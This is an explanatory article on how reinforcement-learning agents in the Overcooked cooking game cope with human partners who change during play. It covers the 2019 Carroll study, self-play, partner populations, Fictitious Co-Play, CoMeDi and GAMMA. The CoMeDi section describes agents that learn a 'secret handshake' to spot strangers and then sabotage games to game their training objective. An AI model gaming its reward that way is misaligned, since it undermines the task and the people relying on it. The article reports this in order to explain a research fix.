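# How trained agents cope with human partners who change during play

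## Overcooked, trained partners and why a changing human is a problem

Human–AI coordination is a field of machine learning that studies how a person and a trained program, called an agent, can work together on a shared task. The agent learns by reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions, receives a numerical reward when things go well, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. This takes millions of moves, far more than any person would play, so agents usually train with other programs and play with people only afterwards. Playing well with a new partner without practising together first is called zero-shot coordination.

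People make coordination harder because they change during play. They get better at the task, take over different parts of it and pick up new habits, often in response to what the agent does. Most experiments on how agents cope with such partners use one cooking game, Overcooked, and a few training methods.

### The game

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) introduced a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked. Two cooks move around a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 time steps, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery adds 20 points to a shared score. At every step, a player can move in one of four directions, stand still or "interact" with whatever is in front of them. The players cannot send messages. In *Unifying Partner and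 Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count over 700 papers that have since used Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination.

The recipe is simple, and the hard part is sharing the kitchen. In the Coordination Ring layout, the cooks have to travel back and forth between two opposite corners. If both go clockwise, or both anticlockwise, they stay out of each other's way. Otherwise they meet head-on. In Counter Circuit, the quick method is to pass onions across a counter in the middle, which helps only if the other cook picks them up. Each of these is a convention, meaning one of several workable ways to divide or time the work, and it succeeds only if both players follow it.

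*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) formally defines conventions and when they are incompatible. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A convention is a pair of policies, one per player, each of which is the best reply to the other. Two conventions are incompatible if combining one player's policy from the first with the other player's policy from the second does not produce a convention.

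To measure how much clashing conventions hurt teamwork, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, trained ten agents separately on each of the five standard kitchens and then paired them with one another, with no human players. They also repeated the training with games that started from situations that had come up when mismatched agents played together. Each agent still practised only with itself, so the ten had no chance to agree on conventions.

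| Kitchen | What it demands | Score with itself | Score with a separately trained agent | The same, after training from varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Not bumping into each other | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each player using the side that suits them | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | Agreeing on a direction | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | Handing things over, since neither can finish a dish alone | 199 | 138 | 193 |
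| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over the counter | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the loss came from agents meeting situations they had never practised, and that Overcooked is a weaker test of coordination than its popularity suggests. The evidence is strong for Forced Coordination, where the gap between an agent's score with itself and its score with a stranger fell from 61 points to 8. It is less clear for Coordination Ring, where scores with strangers doubled but agents' scores with themselves also rose, so the gap fell only from 118 to 71. Gessler and colleagues suspect that this kitchen has two equally good strategies, which would fit a real clash of conventions. A poor score with a new partner is therefore weak evidence of a clash unless researchers have ruled out unfamiliar situations as the cause.

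### Who the agent practises with

The simplest answer is self-play, which trains an agent by pairing it with copies of itself. If $S(\pi,\rho)$ is the average number of points that policies $\pi$ and $\rho$ earn together in one game, self-play searches for the $\pi$ that maximises $S(\pi,\pi)$. Self-play works very well in contests such as Go, but Carroll and colleagues use a toy example to explain why this success need not carry over to games with a shared score. In a contest, the agent plans for the opponent's strongest reply, so an opponent's mistake can only help it. In the example, it expects 3 points and gets 7. With a shared score, the agent plans for the partner's best reply, so it chooses the branch worth 8 points and gets only 1 when the partner makes the wrong move. $S(\pi,\pi)$ is also no higher for clockwise than for anticlockwise movement, so the direction an agent settles on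 depends on chance during training.

A partner population replaces the copies with a set of different trained policies. The agent now maximises the average of $S(\pi,\rho)$ over partners $\rho$ drawn from the set. Zhang and colleagues build theirs by running self-play many times from different random starting points and keeping early, middle and late snapshots of each run, so that the set includes clumsy partners as well as good ones. Some partners holding an onion at one particular spot in Counter Circuit tend to walk left, while others go up to the pot. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) uses 16 partners of varied style and skill and draws one at random for each episode (a single game). Although the partners differ from one another, each one's policy stays fixed throughout the game.

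The third option is a human proxy, a program trained to imitate recorded human play and used in place of a person. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and split them in two. They fitted one imitator to each half, trained their agent with the first and tested it with the second. The fitting is ordinary supervised learning, in which the imitator learns to predict the move a person made from the state of the kitchen. The imitators sometimes got stuck walking into things, so a hand-written rule made them take a random action when that happened. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit they also scored well below the average human when paired with themselves. The larger problem here is that, apart from the unsticking rule, they respond only to the current state of the kitchen, so they learn nothing from repeated collisions with the same agent.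 Carroll and colleagues, who also ran a user study with real people, acknowledge that they modelled the human as stationary and that real humans learn as they play.

### What changes when the partner changes

A stationary partner is one whose policy stays the same throughout the interaction. Such a partner can disappear into the rules of the game. Let $T(s'\mid s,a,b)$ be the probability that kitchen state $s$ turns into $s'$ when the agent does $a$ and the partner does $b$. If the partner's policy is $\rho$, the agent can average over what the partner might do:

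$$T_\rho(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_b \rho(b\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a,b)$$

The partner's action no longer appears on the left. The result is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single decision-maker whose surroundings respond with fixed probabilities, and the partner is one more source of chance in it. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states the general point. Carroll and colleagues applied it directly by placing their imitator inside the game simulator and training the agent as if it were playing alone.

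When the partner is drawn from a population, the problem is a little harder than the basic case, but it is still a problem for one player. The agent does not know which partner it has, but that partner stays the same all game, so the agent can work out which one it is by watching. Biswas and colleagues call this a partially observable problem with a hidden partner type.

A non-stationary partner, whose policy changes during the interaction, breaks the averaging step. One way this happens is that the policy drifts with time, so $\rho(b\mid s)$ becomes $\rho_t(b\mid s)$ and the odds $T_\rho$ drift with it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that the agent's average score can then rise or fall even though the game and the agent's own policy have not changed. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017)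 describes this as a moving target, because the best reply depends on the partner's policy and changes when that policy does. The survey sorts partners into those that do not adapt, those that adapt slowly, with a limit on how much the policy can change per step, and those that can change abruptly and without limit.

In the second case, the partner's choice also depends on the history of play $h$, including the agent's own behaviour, so the policy becomes $\rho(b\mid s,h)$. Each move the agent makes therefore changes both the kitchen and how the partner will behave later.

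In theory, a partner who reacts to past play can still count as stationary if the history is treated as part of the situation. Tit-for-Tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, reacts constantly, yet Hernandez-Leal and colleagues class it as stationary because its rule never changes. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), another survey, gives the example of a fixed player that acts only on its most recent observation. Whether a reactive partner counts as stationary therefore depends on how much of the past is included in the situation. For an agent that sees only the current state of the kitchen, a partner with a memory is non-stationary.

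This fix is also hard to carry out. Two cooks with six actions each have 36 joint moves per step, so ten steps allow more than three quadrillion possible sequences, too many for any agent to practise. Nobody knows the rule a particular person uses to choose their next move from the history of play, either.

### How people change, and who sets the timing

At least three kinds of change matter in practice. The first is learning the game. In the user study of *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024), people's scores rose with the number of games they had played, and about half of the participants described themselves as Overcooked novices. Much of this improvement would presumably happen with any partner, since a newcomer has to learn where the ingredients are.

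A change in the person's role is harder to see. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes people playing a series of games with a trained agent. The team's score stayed flat, while the person delivered a growing share of the dishes. Somebody looking only at the score would have missed this change. The person may have taken over deliveries in response to the agent's habits, or may simply have become quick enough to get to the pot first.

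The third kind of change is a shift of convention, in which a person who knows the game keeps the same job but starts going round the ring in the other direction. This is the change most likely to be a response to the agent, because the only reason to prefer one direction is that the other player has chosen it.

Experimenters often imitate all this with a scheduled switch, a change in the partner's strategy at a time they choose. In *CooT* (2025), the agent plays a few episodes with a program that has one built-in preference, such as avoiding the dishes, and then suddenly faces a program with a different one. *CooT* gives the reason that human partners often change strategy in the middle of a task. But many of those human changes are reactive, meaning the person makes them in response to the agent. A scheduled switch is the first kind of non-stationarity above, the drift with time. The agent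 has to notice it and find a new reply, but nothing the agent did earlier could have caused or prevented it.

### Two players in a corridor

A small calculation shows how much this matters. It is an illustration, and the numbers come from no experiment.

An agent and a person walk towards each other along a corridor two lanes wide and collide. After each collision, each of them either stays in the same lane or switches. If exactly one switches, they pass; otherwise they collide again. Suppose the person switches with probability 0.9 each time. An agent that always stays then gets past after 1/0.9, or about 1.1, collisions on average, while an agent that always switches needs 1/0.1, or 10. If the person never switches, the agent that always switches gets past after one collision and the agent that always stays never gets past, so which policy is better depends on the person.

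With a scheduled switch, the person changes from the first habit to the second at, say, the fiftieth meeting. An agent that has never yielded soon has good evidence of the change, since three failures in a row would happen only one time in a thousand under the old habit. It can then start yielding, so it loses little.

Suppose instead that the person reacts to the agent. They step aside with probability 0.9 until the agent has yielded three times, and from then on they hold their lane. If the agent never yields, the person never changes, and the pair average 1.1 collisions per meeting. If the agent always yields, they collide more often at first, but exactly once per meeting after the person has changed. The agent that always yields has more collisions on average over ten meetings (12.7 against 11.1), draws level at about the twenty-fifth, and has fewer over a hundred (103 against 111). An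 agent that measured the 0.9 and treated it as fixed would never yield, so its data would keep confirming that figure.

In Coordination Ring, Carroll and colleagues noticed behavior close to that of the never-yielding agent. Agents trained without human data usually stuck to one direction and kept colliding with their human partners until the humans gave way.

Mutual adaptation, in which both players adjust to each other, can fail even when each of them is being sensible. Suppose that after every collision the agent and the person each choose the best reply to what the other did last time. If both have just stepped across, both will hold next time, then both will step across again, and so on for ever. Biswas and colleagues warn more generally that an agent that treats the person as stationary may set off further changes in the person's policy, and play can then oscillate or drift without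 settling on any convention.

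## The 2019 Overcooked study and the people who learned the agent's habits

Carroll and colleagues built their version of Overcooked to test whether agents that have only practised with programs like themselves play badly with people, and whether adding a model of human play to the training helps. Their evidence suggests that both are true. They also noticed that the people in their experiment adapted to the agents. They had not planned for this, and it probably made the weakest agents look better than they were.

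### Recording people and copying them

Carroll and colleagues recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for short paid tasks, and recorded pairs of them cooking together. A full recording ran for about 1,200 time steps, three times as long as the games in the later tests. The team discarded recordings that ended early and those that scored below roughly what one person could score alone, so the imitators learned only from pairs who had cooperated at least passably. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), a later paper that uses the same five kitchens, is the source for the descriptions of them below.

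| Kitchen | Layout | Recordings kept | Cut-off score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One open room, with a single pot at the top and the serving counter at the bottom right | 16 | 220 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two separate areas, each with everything a cook needs, and two shared pots between them; the left cook is close to the serving counter, the right cook close to the onions | 17 | 280 |
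| Coordination Ring | A small loop, with onions, dishes and serving counter at the bottom left and two pots at the top right | 16 | 150 |
| Forced Coordination | Two separate areas, with onions and dishes on the left, pots and serving counter on the right | 12 | 160 |
| Counter Circuit | A larger loop around a long central counter, with pots, onions, dishes and serving counter on four different sides | 15 | 180 |

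Nobody can finish a soup alone in Forced Coordination, so the cut-off there must have had some other basis.

The imitator was the agent's training partner and the human proxy was its test partner. Both are small neural networks that take as input 64 numbers describing the current state of the kitchen, such as the cook's distance from the nearest onion, dish and pot, the other cook's position, and the direction the cook is facing. The team trained five networks on each half of a kitchen's recordings and picked one from each group by hand, choosing a proxy that scored slightly higher than the imitator. They wanted this gap because an imitator usually plays a little worse than the person it copies.

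Both networks sometimes got stuck, and a rule freed them after three or more steps in the same position. This rule is the only part of the human proxy that depends on the past.

Later researchers had similar trouble with imitators. *Mastering Zero-Shot Interactions in Cooperative and Competitive Simultaneous Games* (2024) reports that imitators trained on a small set of human games stayed on one spot most of the time. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) describes short pass-or-fail tests that researchers ran on the best imitator for each of four new kitchens. On average, the imitators passed 21% of the tests of coping with different kitchen states, 45% of the tests of coping with different partners, and 29% of the partner tests that also involved memory. A good score with such a partner therefore shows that an agent can work with a clumsy cook of fixed habits, but not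 how well it would work with an alert person.

### The agents

Besides the self-play agent, Carroll and colleagues tested one from population-based training, in which every pair in a group of three agents practised together. At intervals, a copy of the best agent, with slightly altered training settings, replaced the worst. The researchers hoped that meeting several partners would make the agents more flexible. But the group was tiny, and copying the best agent over the worst would tend to make its members alike, so it offered much less variety than the partner populations in later work.

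The human-trained agent practised with the imitator. An agent that trained with a competent imitator from the start usually learned to let the imitator score the points and never became a good cook itself. The team therefore started with self-play and gradually replaced the agent's copy of itself with the imitator. They skipped the self-play stage in Forced Coordination, where both players have to work to score.

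The team also tried two planners, which search ahead for good sequences of moves and need no training. The joint planner computes a near-optimal plan for both cooks, makes its own first move, and replans after each move by the partner. Every plan has the partner making the best move next. The other planner uses the imitator to predict the partner's next moves. The search was so slow that the team could run the planners in only two of the five kitchens.

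The team also tested two agents for comparison. One was the imitator itself, playing as the agent. The other, which the team called the gold standard, had trained with the human proxy, the same partner it would meet in the test. Its score is an estimate of the most any agent could earn with that partner.

### Results with the human proxy

In the first comparison, each agent played 400-step games with the human proxy instead of a person, and the team averaged the scores over 100 games for each of five training runs. The self-play and population-based agents scored very well with partners like themselves, but with the proxy they struggled to match even the plain imitator. The agent trained with a model of human play outscored both and came closer to the gold standard.

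The self-play agent scores lower with the proxy than with a copy of itself partly because the proxy is a weaker cook, not because they coordinate badly. The gold standard also scored lower with the proxy than self-play agents do with each other. Comparing the self-play agent with the gold standard is more informative, because both played with the proxy but only the gold standard had been trained to work with it, and the gold standard scored much higher.

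The joint planner scored even higher than the learning agents when paired with itself, but its score also collapsed with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues attributed much of this to timing, since the planner plans for a partner who moves optimally and the proxy is much slower. When they gave the planner the proxy's exact policy, the score recovered. When they gave it the imitator's policy instead, it did badly, because the two cooks got stuck in loops for the rest of the game. The team had made every player in these runs deterministic to save computing time, so no random move broke the loops. The imitator and the proxy came from the same kitchen, method and pool of players, but they differed enough that a planner relying completely on the imitator's policy did badly with the proxy. Real people presumably differ from the imitator more than the proxy does.

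### Sixty people

For the user study, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people aged 20 to 59, again on Mechanical Turk. Each person played with one type of agent (self-play, population-based or human-trained) in all five kitchens. Each game lasted 400 steps, and the kitchens came in the same order as in the recordings of human pairs.

The team had trained a separate network for each kitchen, so a person met a new agent in every kitchen, though one trained in the same way. Someone who learned the Cramped Room agent's usual route could not use that knowledge in the next game, so people had to do most of their learning about a particular agent within 400 steps. Some later studies leave even less time. In the user study of *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, 73 people played one 200-step game with each of six agents, and after each game they rated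 statements such as "The agent adapted to me when making decisions."

Teams with the human-trained agent scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the best of the other teams in the remaining two. An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, showed an effect of agent type on score after accounting for the kitchen (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01). In follow-up comparisons, teams with the human-trained agent outscored those with the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-based agent (p < .01).

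This result is less firm than the p-values make it look. The team inspected the games by hand and removed 41 of at most 300. In some, the person had done nothing or the game had ended early. In many others, people had made little attempt to cook and had mostly watched the agent or got in its way. The team guessed that these people were testing where the agent would break, since they knew they were playing with an AI. With the uncooperative games left in, the lead over the population-based agent stayed significant, but the lead over the self-play agent fell just short of significance (p = .06). The overall result was then F(2,250) = 4.10, for which Carroll and colleagues also report p < .01, but those figures give a p-value of about .018.

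The analysis also treated each game as a separate data point, though each person played up to five. Games by the same person tend to be similar, so 60 people provide less evidence than 224 degrees of freedom imply. The NeurIPS conference accepted Carroll and colleagues' paper, but one reviewer noted that the error bars in the main chart overlapped in all but two kitchens. Another suspected learning effects, because people always seemed to have played the kitchens in the same order. The fixed order does little harm to the comparison between agents, since all three groups followed it, but it makes the kitchens hard to compare with each other because everyone had four games of practice before the last one.

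The human-trained agent did best where both the imitator and the training were good. In Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, people playing with it outscored both pairs of people and people playing with the other agents. Vitalab (2019), a university lab that posts notes on research papers, counts each kitchen once per starting position and likewise finds that the agent's teams beat human pairs in five cases out of ten. From the other position in Asymmetric Advantages, the agent had learned to leave most of the hard work to its partner. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the imitator copied people poorly, and the agent gained less from practising with it. Carroll and colleagues describe this explanation of the differences between kitchens as speculation.

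Beating human pairs is also a lower bar than it sounds, because the team took the human scores at step 400 of longer games, when two strangers may still have been working out how to share the kitchen.

### How the rigid agents failed

Carroll and colleagues describe the failures they saw, but say that this section is speculative. They don't report how often each failure happened, so the descriptions show what can go wrong but not how much each failure hurt performance.

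In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent had learned to use only the top pot, which worked well in training because its copy did the same. People use both pots. When there is soup in the top pot, the agent waits for its partner to deliver it. If the person has decided to fill the bottom pot instead, the agent keeps waiting and the person works alone. The agent has the skills to help with the bottom pot, but it had almost never seen a partner use that pot in training, so it had no reason to learn how to respond. The human-trained agent used whichever pot suited the situation.

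The collisions in Coordination Ring also come from training. The self-play agent usually goes the same way round on a given errand, such as carrying an onion to the pots. The copies it trained with did the same, so they seldom met head-on. When a person comes from the other side, the agent keeps trying to move forward, probably because it has had little practice at doing anything else in that position. Once the person has given way and remembers the agent's direction, they can go round with it, and the score recovers although the agent acts as it did before.

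The human-trained agent could lead or follow, depending on what it was carrying. When it was carrying a dish to collect a soup, it took the shorter path even if a person was in the way. When it was carrying onions, it tended to adapt to the person's route. This is probably because the imitator, like the people it copied, went both ways round the ring, so the agent had practised both situations.

Carroll and colleagues call this agent more adaptive, but its policy did not change during play. It was a fixed network whose only input was the current state of the kitchen, so it could respond to where a person was standing but not to which way they had gone on earlier trips. It could not distinguish a person who always went clockwise from one who changed direction every trip when they were standing in the same place.

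People, by contrast, did remember how their partner behaved. In the Cramped Room layout, the self-play and population-based agents delivered soup by moving right and then down to the serving counter. A person standing in the top right corner blocked this route. The agents could have got round the person by going down first, which took one extra move, but they stuck to their usual route. Players worked this out during the game and learned to keep out of that corner. In the terms used for non-stationary partners, this is a reactive change, because the agent's habit caused it and people playing with a different agent would have learned something else.

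### Why the gap shrank with real people

The human-trained agent's lead was smaller with people than with the proxy. Carroll and colleagues guess that this is because people, unlike the proxy, can adapt to an agent and learn how to get good play from it. This would help the self-play and population-based agents most, because their odd habits give a person more to learn and work around than the human-trained agent's do.

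A little notation shows what the guess claims. With $S$ for the average joint score, as before, let $h_0$ be the way a person plays on first meeting an agent, and $h_\pi$ the way they play once they are used to agent $\pi$. The gain from the person's adaptation is then

$$A(\pi)=S(\pi,h_\pi)-S(\pi,h_0).$$

If $\sigma$ is the self-play agent and $\beta$ the human-trained one, the lead of $\beta$ after people have adapted is

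$$S(\beta,h_\beta)-S(\sigma,h_\sigma)=\big[S(\beta,h_0)-S(\sigma,h_0)\big]-\big[A(\sigma)-A(\beta)\big].$$

The first bracket is the human-trained agent's lead over the self-play agent when the person never adapts, which a test with the proxy is meant to measure. The second is how much more people gain by adapting to the self-play agent than by adapting to the human-trained one. If it is positive, the lead shrinks. An agent's weakness may then not appear in the score because the person has learned to work around it.

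Carroll and colleagues measured neither $A(\sigma)$ nor $A(\beta)$. They report one average score per game, which mixes the early steps, when a person is still bumping into the agent, with the later ones. They could have run a simple check by comparing the first and second halves of each game, since the guess implies that people playing with the self-play agent should improve more.

The gap could also have shrunk for reasons other than adaptation. The team acknowledges that the proxy is probably more like the imitator than any real person is, so the test with the proxy favoured the agent that had trained with the imitator. In Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the proxy was a much worse cook than the average person, so real people may have raised every team's score there simply by being competent. The two tests also used different agents. After the user study, the team found better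 training settings, retrained the agents and updated the results with the proxy, but did not repeat the study with people, which may explain some of the difference between the two sets of results.

The guess is still plausible. In Cramped Room, people learned to avoid a blocked corner, and there is no obvious reason why they would not also learn to avoid a head-on collision. It is unknown how much of the shrinkage this explains. Leaving out the uncooperative players may also have biased the evidence. Some of them had reacted to the agent too, by getting in its way, so the remaining sample is mostly people whose changes helped the team.

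A team score can also hide a person's learning when the agent needs little help. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* attributes its flat team scores to the agent's ability to do most of the cooking alone, which meant that how much the person had learned hardly mattered. Pairs of people playing without the agent got better from game to game.

Carroll and colleagues add that the human-trained agent could not learn to take advantage of human adaptation, because the imitator it trained with never adapted. This follows from the training setup, and they did not test it separately. Suppose the agent held its direction in Coordination Ring for the first few collisions. A person might learn the direction, and the two could then circulate freely for the rest of the game. The imitator would respond to the tenth collision with the same probabilities as the first, so holding a direction would bring no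 later benefit. Training therefore rewards the agent only for how well it gets out of the current collision. The agent may still hold its ground when that is the better immediate response, as it did when carrying a dish, but it has had no chance to learn that doing so can change what a partner does later.

### Proposals for partners who learn

Carroll and colleagues list several ways forward, which differ in how well they would cope with a person who reacts to the agent. One is to keep collecting games between people and the current agent, and to refit the imitator each time. The imitator would then learn from people who had begun to work around that agent. But each refitted imitator would still be fixed, and once the agent had trained with it, the agent's behaviour would change and people's might too.

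Another proposal is to fit several imitators to different people, decide during play which one the current partner most resembles, and choose moves to suit. A related idea is meta-learning, which trains an agent to adjust quickly to a new partner. Either would let the agent use what it has seen of its current partner, which the 2019 agent could not do. But an agent with several fixed imitators would still treat the person as one of a set of types, and could not represent someone who is changing from one type to another because of what the agent does.

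Only the last proposal by Carroll and colleagues deals directly with people who learn. They suggest a human model with a memory of earlier play (a recurrent network), or an explicit model of how people learn. In the notation for non-stationary partners, the model's policy would become $\rho(b\mid s,h)$, where $h$ is the history of play. An agent trained with such a partner could learn that its own habits shape the partner's. A NeurIPS reviewer had pointed them to robotics research that already modelled how people adapt to a robot.

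To learn how people adapt to an agent, an imitator would need recordings of people playing with that agent. The 2019 recordings show people learning to play with other people, who adjust in return and so teach different lessons from a self-play agent that never moves aside. The 2019 user study did pair people with agents, but it had only about 20 people for each type of agent. The set of recordings is also small, with at most 17 per kitchen, but it became a standard resource. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* assumes 20 to 50 recorded games because that is roughly the size of this set, and it uses Carroll and colleagues' human-trained agent as a baseline.

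## Training with many different partners that never change

The imitators in the 2019 study were clumsy cooks, and recording people to train better ones takes time and money. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) proposed training agents with a wide range of programs instead of using human recordings. They assume that working with people means adapting quickly to each person's strengths, weaknesses and preferences. In their view, an agent can learn to do this in advance by practising with many different partners, because a new person will then resemble some of them closely enough for the agent to cope without being retrained during play.

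### The case for variety

Let $H$ be the distribution of policies that people use in the game. The best agent for playing with people is the policy $\pi$ with the highest average score $\mathbb{E}_{\rho\sim H}[S(\pi,\rho)]$. Nobody knows $H$, so researchers train the agent with a partner population, or pool, instead. The more the pool resembles $H$, the better the agent should do with people.

Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, turn this idea into a theorem. They suppose that each person plays for a private reward that may differ from the game's score, such as a bonus for cooking with tomatoes. For any margin $\varepsilon>0$, they prove that some distribution of private rewards produces a pool with the following property. If $\hat\pi$ is the best agent for that pool, then

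$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho\sim H}[S(\hat\pi,\rho)]\;\ge\;\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\rho\sim H}[S(\pi,\rho)]-\varepsilon .$$

The agent performs within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible agent for real people, without having trained with any. The proof relies on the claim that any fixed human policy can be explained by some private reward. This is easy to satisfy, because a constant reward makes all policies equally good, so any policy is optimal. The theorem therefore shows that a good pool exists, but gives little help in finding it.

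Yu and colleagues' theorem covers only human policies that are "non-adaptive and consistent", meaning that a person's moves depend only on the current state of the kitchen. If the moves also depend on what the agent did earlier, the theorem guarantees nothing.

### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse and colleagues introduced Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), which Zhang and colleagues follow when they fill a pool with early, middle and late copies of agents from separate self-play runs. The researchers then freeze the pool and train a new agent with it. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* describes a version with eight runs and three saved copies from each, which makes a pool of 24. Because the frozen partners learn nothing, the new agent has to do all the adjusting. Yu and colleagues recommend giving it access to the history of the game so that it can work out what its partner intends.

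An early copy plays like a beginner but never improves. A real beginner may play like an early copy in the first game and like a finished agent in the sixth. The FCP agent has practised with both kinds of player, but never with one who changes from one kind to the other during a game.

Strouse and colleagues tested FCP in Overcooked and report that people strongly preferred playing with it over any of the alternatives, including an agent trained with an imitator of human play. Later comparisons are mixed and depend a good deal on how well each team trained its agents. When Yu and colleagues retrained FCP, it scored about 96 with a human proxy in Counter Circuit, where the best result they found in earlier papers was about 55.

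### Conventions that clash on purpose

FCP leaves its variety to chance, so separate training runs may settle on much the same strategy. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, look for differences that matter to a partner. Two teams might divide the cooking identically and only walk different routes. A difference is trivial unless swapping players between the teams lowers the score, which shows that their conventions clash.

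Their method, CoMeDi, trains conventions one at a time and rewards each new one for clashing with the earlier ones. Let $\pi^*$ be whichever earlier convention works best with the new one, $\pi_n$. Training then maximises

$$S(\pi_n,\pi_n)-\alpha\,S(\pi_n,\pi^*)+\beta\,M(\pi_n,\pi^*),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The first term rewards playing well with a copy of itself, and the second penalises playing well with $\pi^*$.

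The third term, $M$, prevents agents from making two conventions look different when the cooking is the same. With only the first two terms, an agent can learn a secret handshake, such as putting a plate in an odd place at the start. If its partner does not pick up the plate, the partner must be a stranger, and the agent sabotages the game to keep $S(\pi_n,\pi^*)$ low. $M$ is the score from games that begin with a random mixture of moves from both conventions and then, without notice, continue as ordinary self-play. The agent can then no longer tell from an odd position that its partner is a stranger, so sabotage loses points. In a small test game, two players move along a line, and stepping off it ends the game with a large penalty. Agents trained without the third term stepped off in 16% of games with the earlier convention, and agents trained with it never did.

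Sarkar and colleagues built eight conventions this way for each kitchen and trained one agent to imitate all of them while also playing well with itself. They tested it with people. They could write human-like partners by hand for their two smaller test games, but considered this infeasible in Overcooked because people behave unpredictably, for instance by adapting to their partners.

Twenty-five people played in Cramped Room and then in Coordination Ring. In each kitchen, they first played two games alone and then two 40-second rounds with each of four agents, in random order. In Coordination Ring, teams with the CoMeDi agent served an average of 3.68 dishes per round, compared with 2.48 for the same method without the third term, 2.24 for an agent trained on a pool whose members differed only statistically in their moves, and 2.08 for self-play. Eight other people, who had also played with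 all the agents, averaged 3.25 dishes with an expert human partner. The CoMeDi agent's lead over the expert is borderline significant (p = .045) and compares different groups of people. The agent also came first in Cramped Room, with 4.72 dishes.

The study contains some hints about people who change during play. Sarkar and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of the eight conventions each moment of play belonged to. It clearly classified 2,349 of 5,000 moments in Coordination Ring. Twenty people mostly followed the first convention, three the eighth and two the third, but nobody stuck to one throughout. One person's moments were 65% the eighth convention and 27% the first. Perhaps this person changed direction partway through, or played a style that resembles both. The order of the moments would help to tell which, but the published figures are totals.

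The agent could not follow such a change because it had no memory. One participant complained that it would break the flow of the game after a while. Sarkar and colleagues attribute this to the missing memory, since the agent may drop a convention it has already established with the person. They also say it handles transitions between conventions badly. In Cramped Room, some of the agents pick up an onion and wait for the person to fetch a plate. If the person doesn't, these agents stand still, because no convention in training included that situation.

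### Partners from a generative model

A pool of eight or 24 programs leaves out playing styles that fall between those of its members. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* fills these gaps with GAMMA, a method that trains a generative model on recorded games and uses it to produce new partners. The model's encoder compresses a player's style in a stretch of play into 16 numbers, written $z$. Its decoder predicts the player's next move from $z$ and the play so far. The model's training pushes the $z$ values towards a standard bell-shaped distribution, so a random draw should give a plausible player. For each of the agent's training games, the researchers draw a new $z$, and the decoder plays the partner.

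The recordings can come from a pool of programs or from people. When the researchers have only a few human recordings, they first train the model on the programs' recordings and then fine-tune it on the human ones. They then draw $z$ from near its average value for the human recordings, so their agent practises mostly with partners that play somewhat like people.

A GAMMA partner is closer to a changing person than a rule $\rho(b\mid s)$ is, because its decoder also uses earlier play and could in principle react to the agent. But $z$ stays the same for the whole game. The model can also only reproduce reactions that occur in its training recordings, which it processes in 100-step segments, and recordings of frozen programs contain no partner who is still learning.

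The researchers tested nine agents, in random order, with 80 people in 60-second games. The games used Counter Circuit and a harder version, Multi-strategy Counter, where players can make onion or tomato soup. MEP, one of the other pools they used, is a variant of FCP with a training bonus for varied behaviour.

| Training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| FCP pool | 26 | 34 |
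| GAMMA model of the FCP pool | 58 | 65 |
| CoMeDi pool | 57 | 27 |
| GAMMA model of the CoMeDi pool | 72 | 35 |
| MEP pool | 76 | 64 |
| GAMMA model of the MEP pool | 81 | 88 |
| Imitator of human play (the 2019 method) | 54 | 85 |
| GAMMA model of human play | 60 | 78 |
| GAMMA model of the MEP pool, adjusted to human play | 91 | 93 |

Replacing the original partners with a generative model raised the score in seven of eight comparisons, and six of those increases were statistically significant. The paper's text puts the best agent's leads over its strongest competitors at 60% and 43%, but the leads calculated from its table are about 20% and 9%. The 9% lead, over the 2019 method in the harder kitchen, is not significant (p = .43). The evidence therefore does not show that training with such varied partners beats training with one imitator of real people in the kitchen with the most possible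 strategies.

The CoMeDi rows show another limit. Mixing onion and tomato strategies can leave a pot that nobody can use, and CoMeDi's training avoided having both kinds of agent in its pool. It never discovered tomato soup. GAMMA's generative model, trained on CoMeDi's games, can blend the strategies it has seen, but it did not discover tomato soup either.

### Unfamiliar kitchens and unfamiliar partners

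Gessler and colleagues question what this variety of partners achieves. They tried the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online and found that even in Cramped Room they broke down when a person left plates on several counters. The agents could still perform every step of the recipe, but they stood in a corner or kept putting down and picking up the same onion. They failed because the kitchen looked different from anything in their training, not because the person had chosen a clashing convention.

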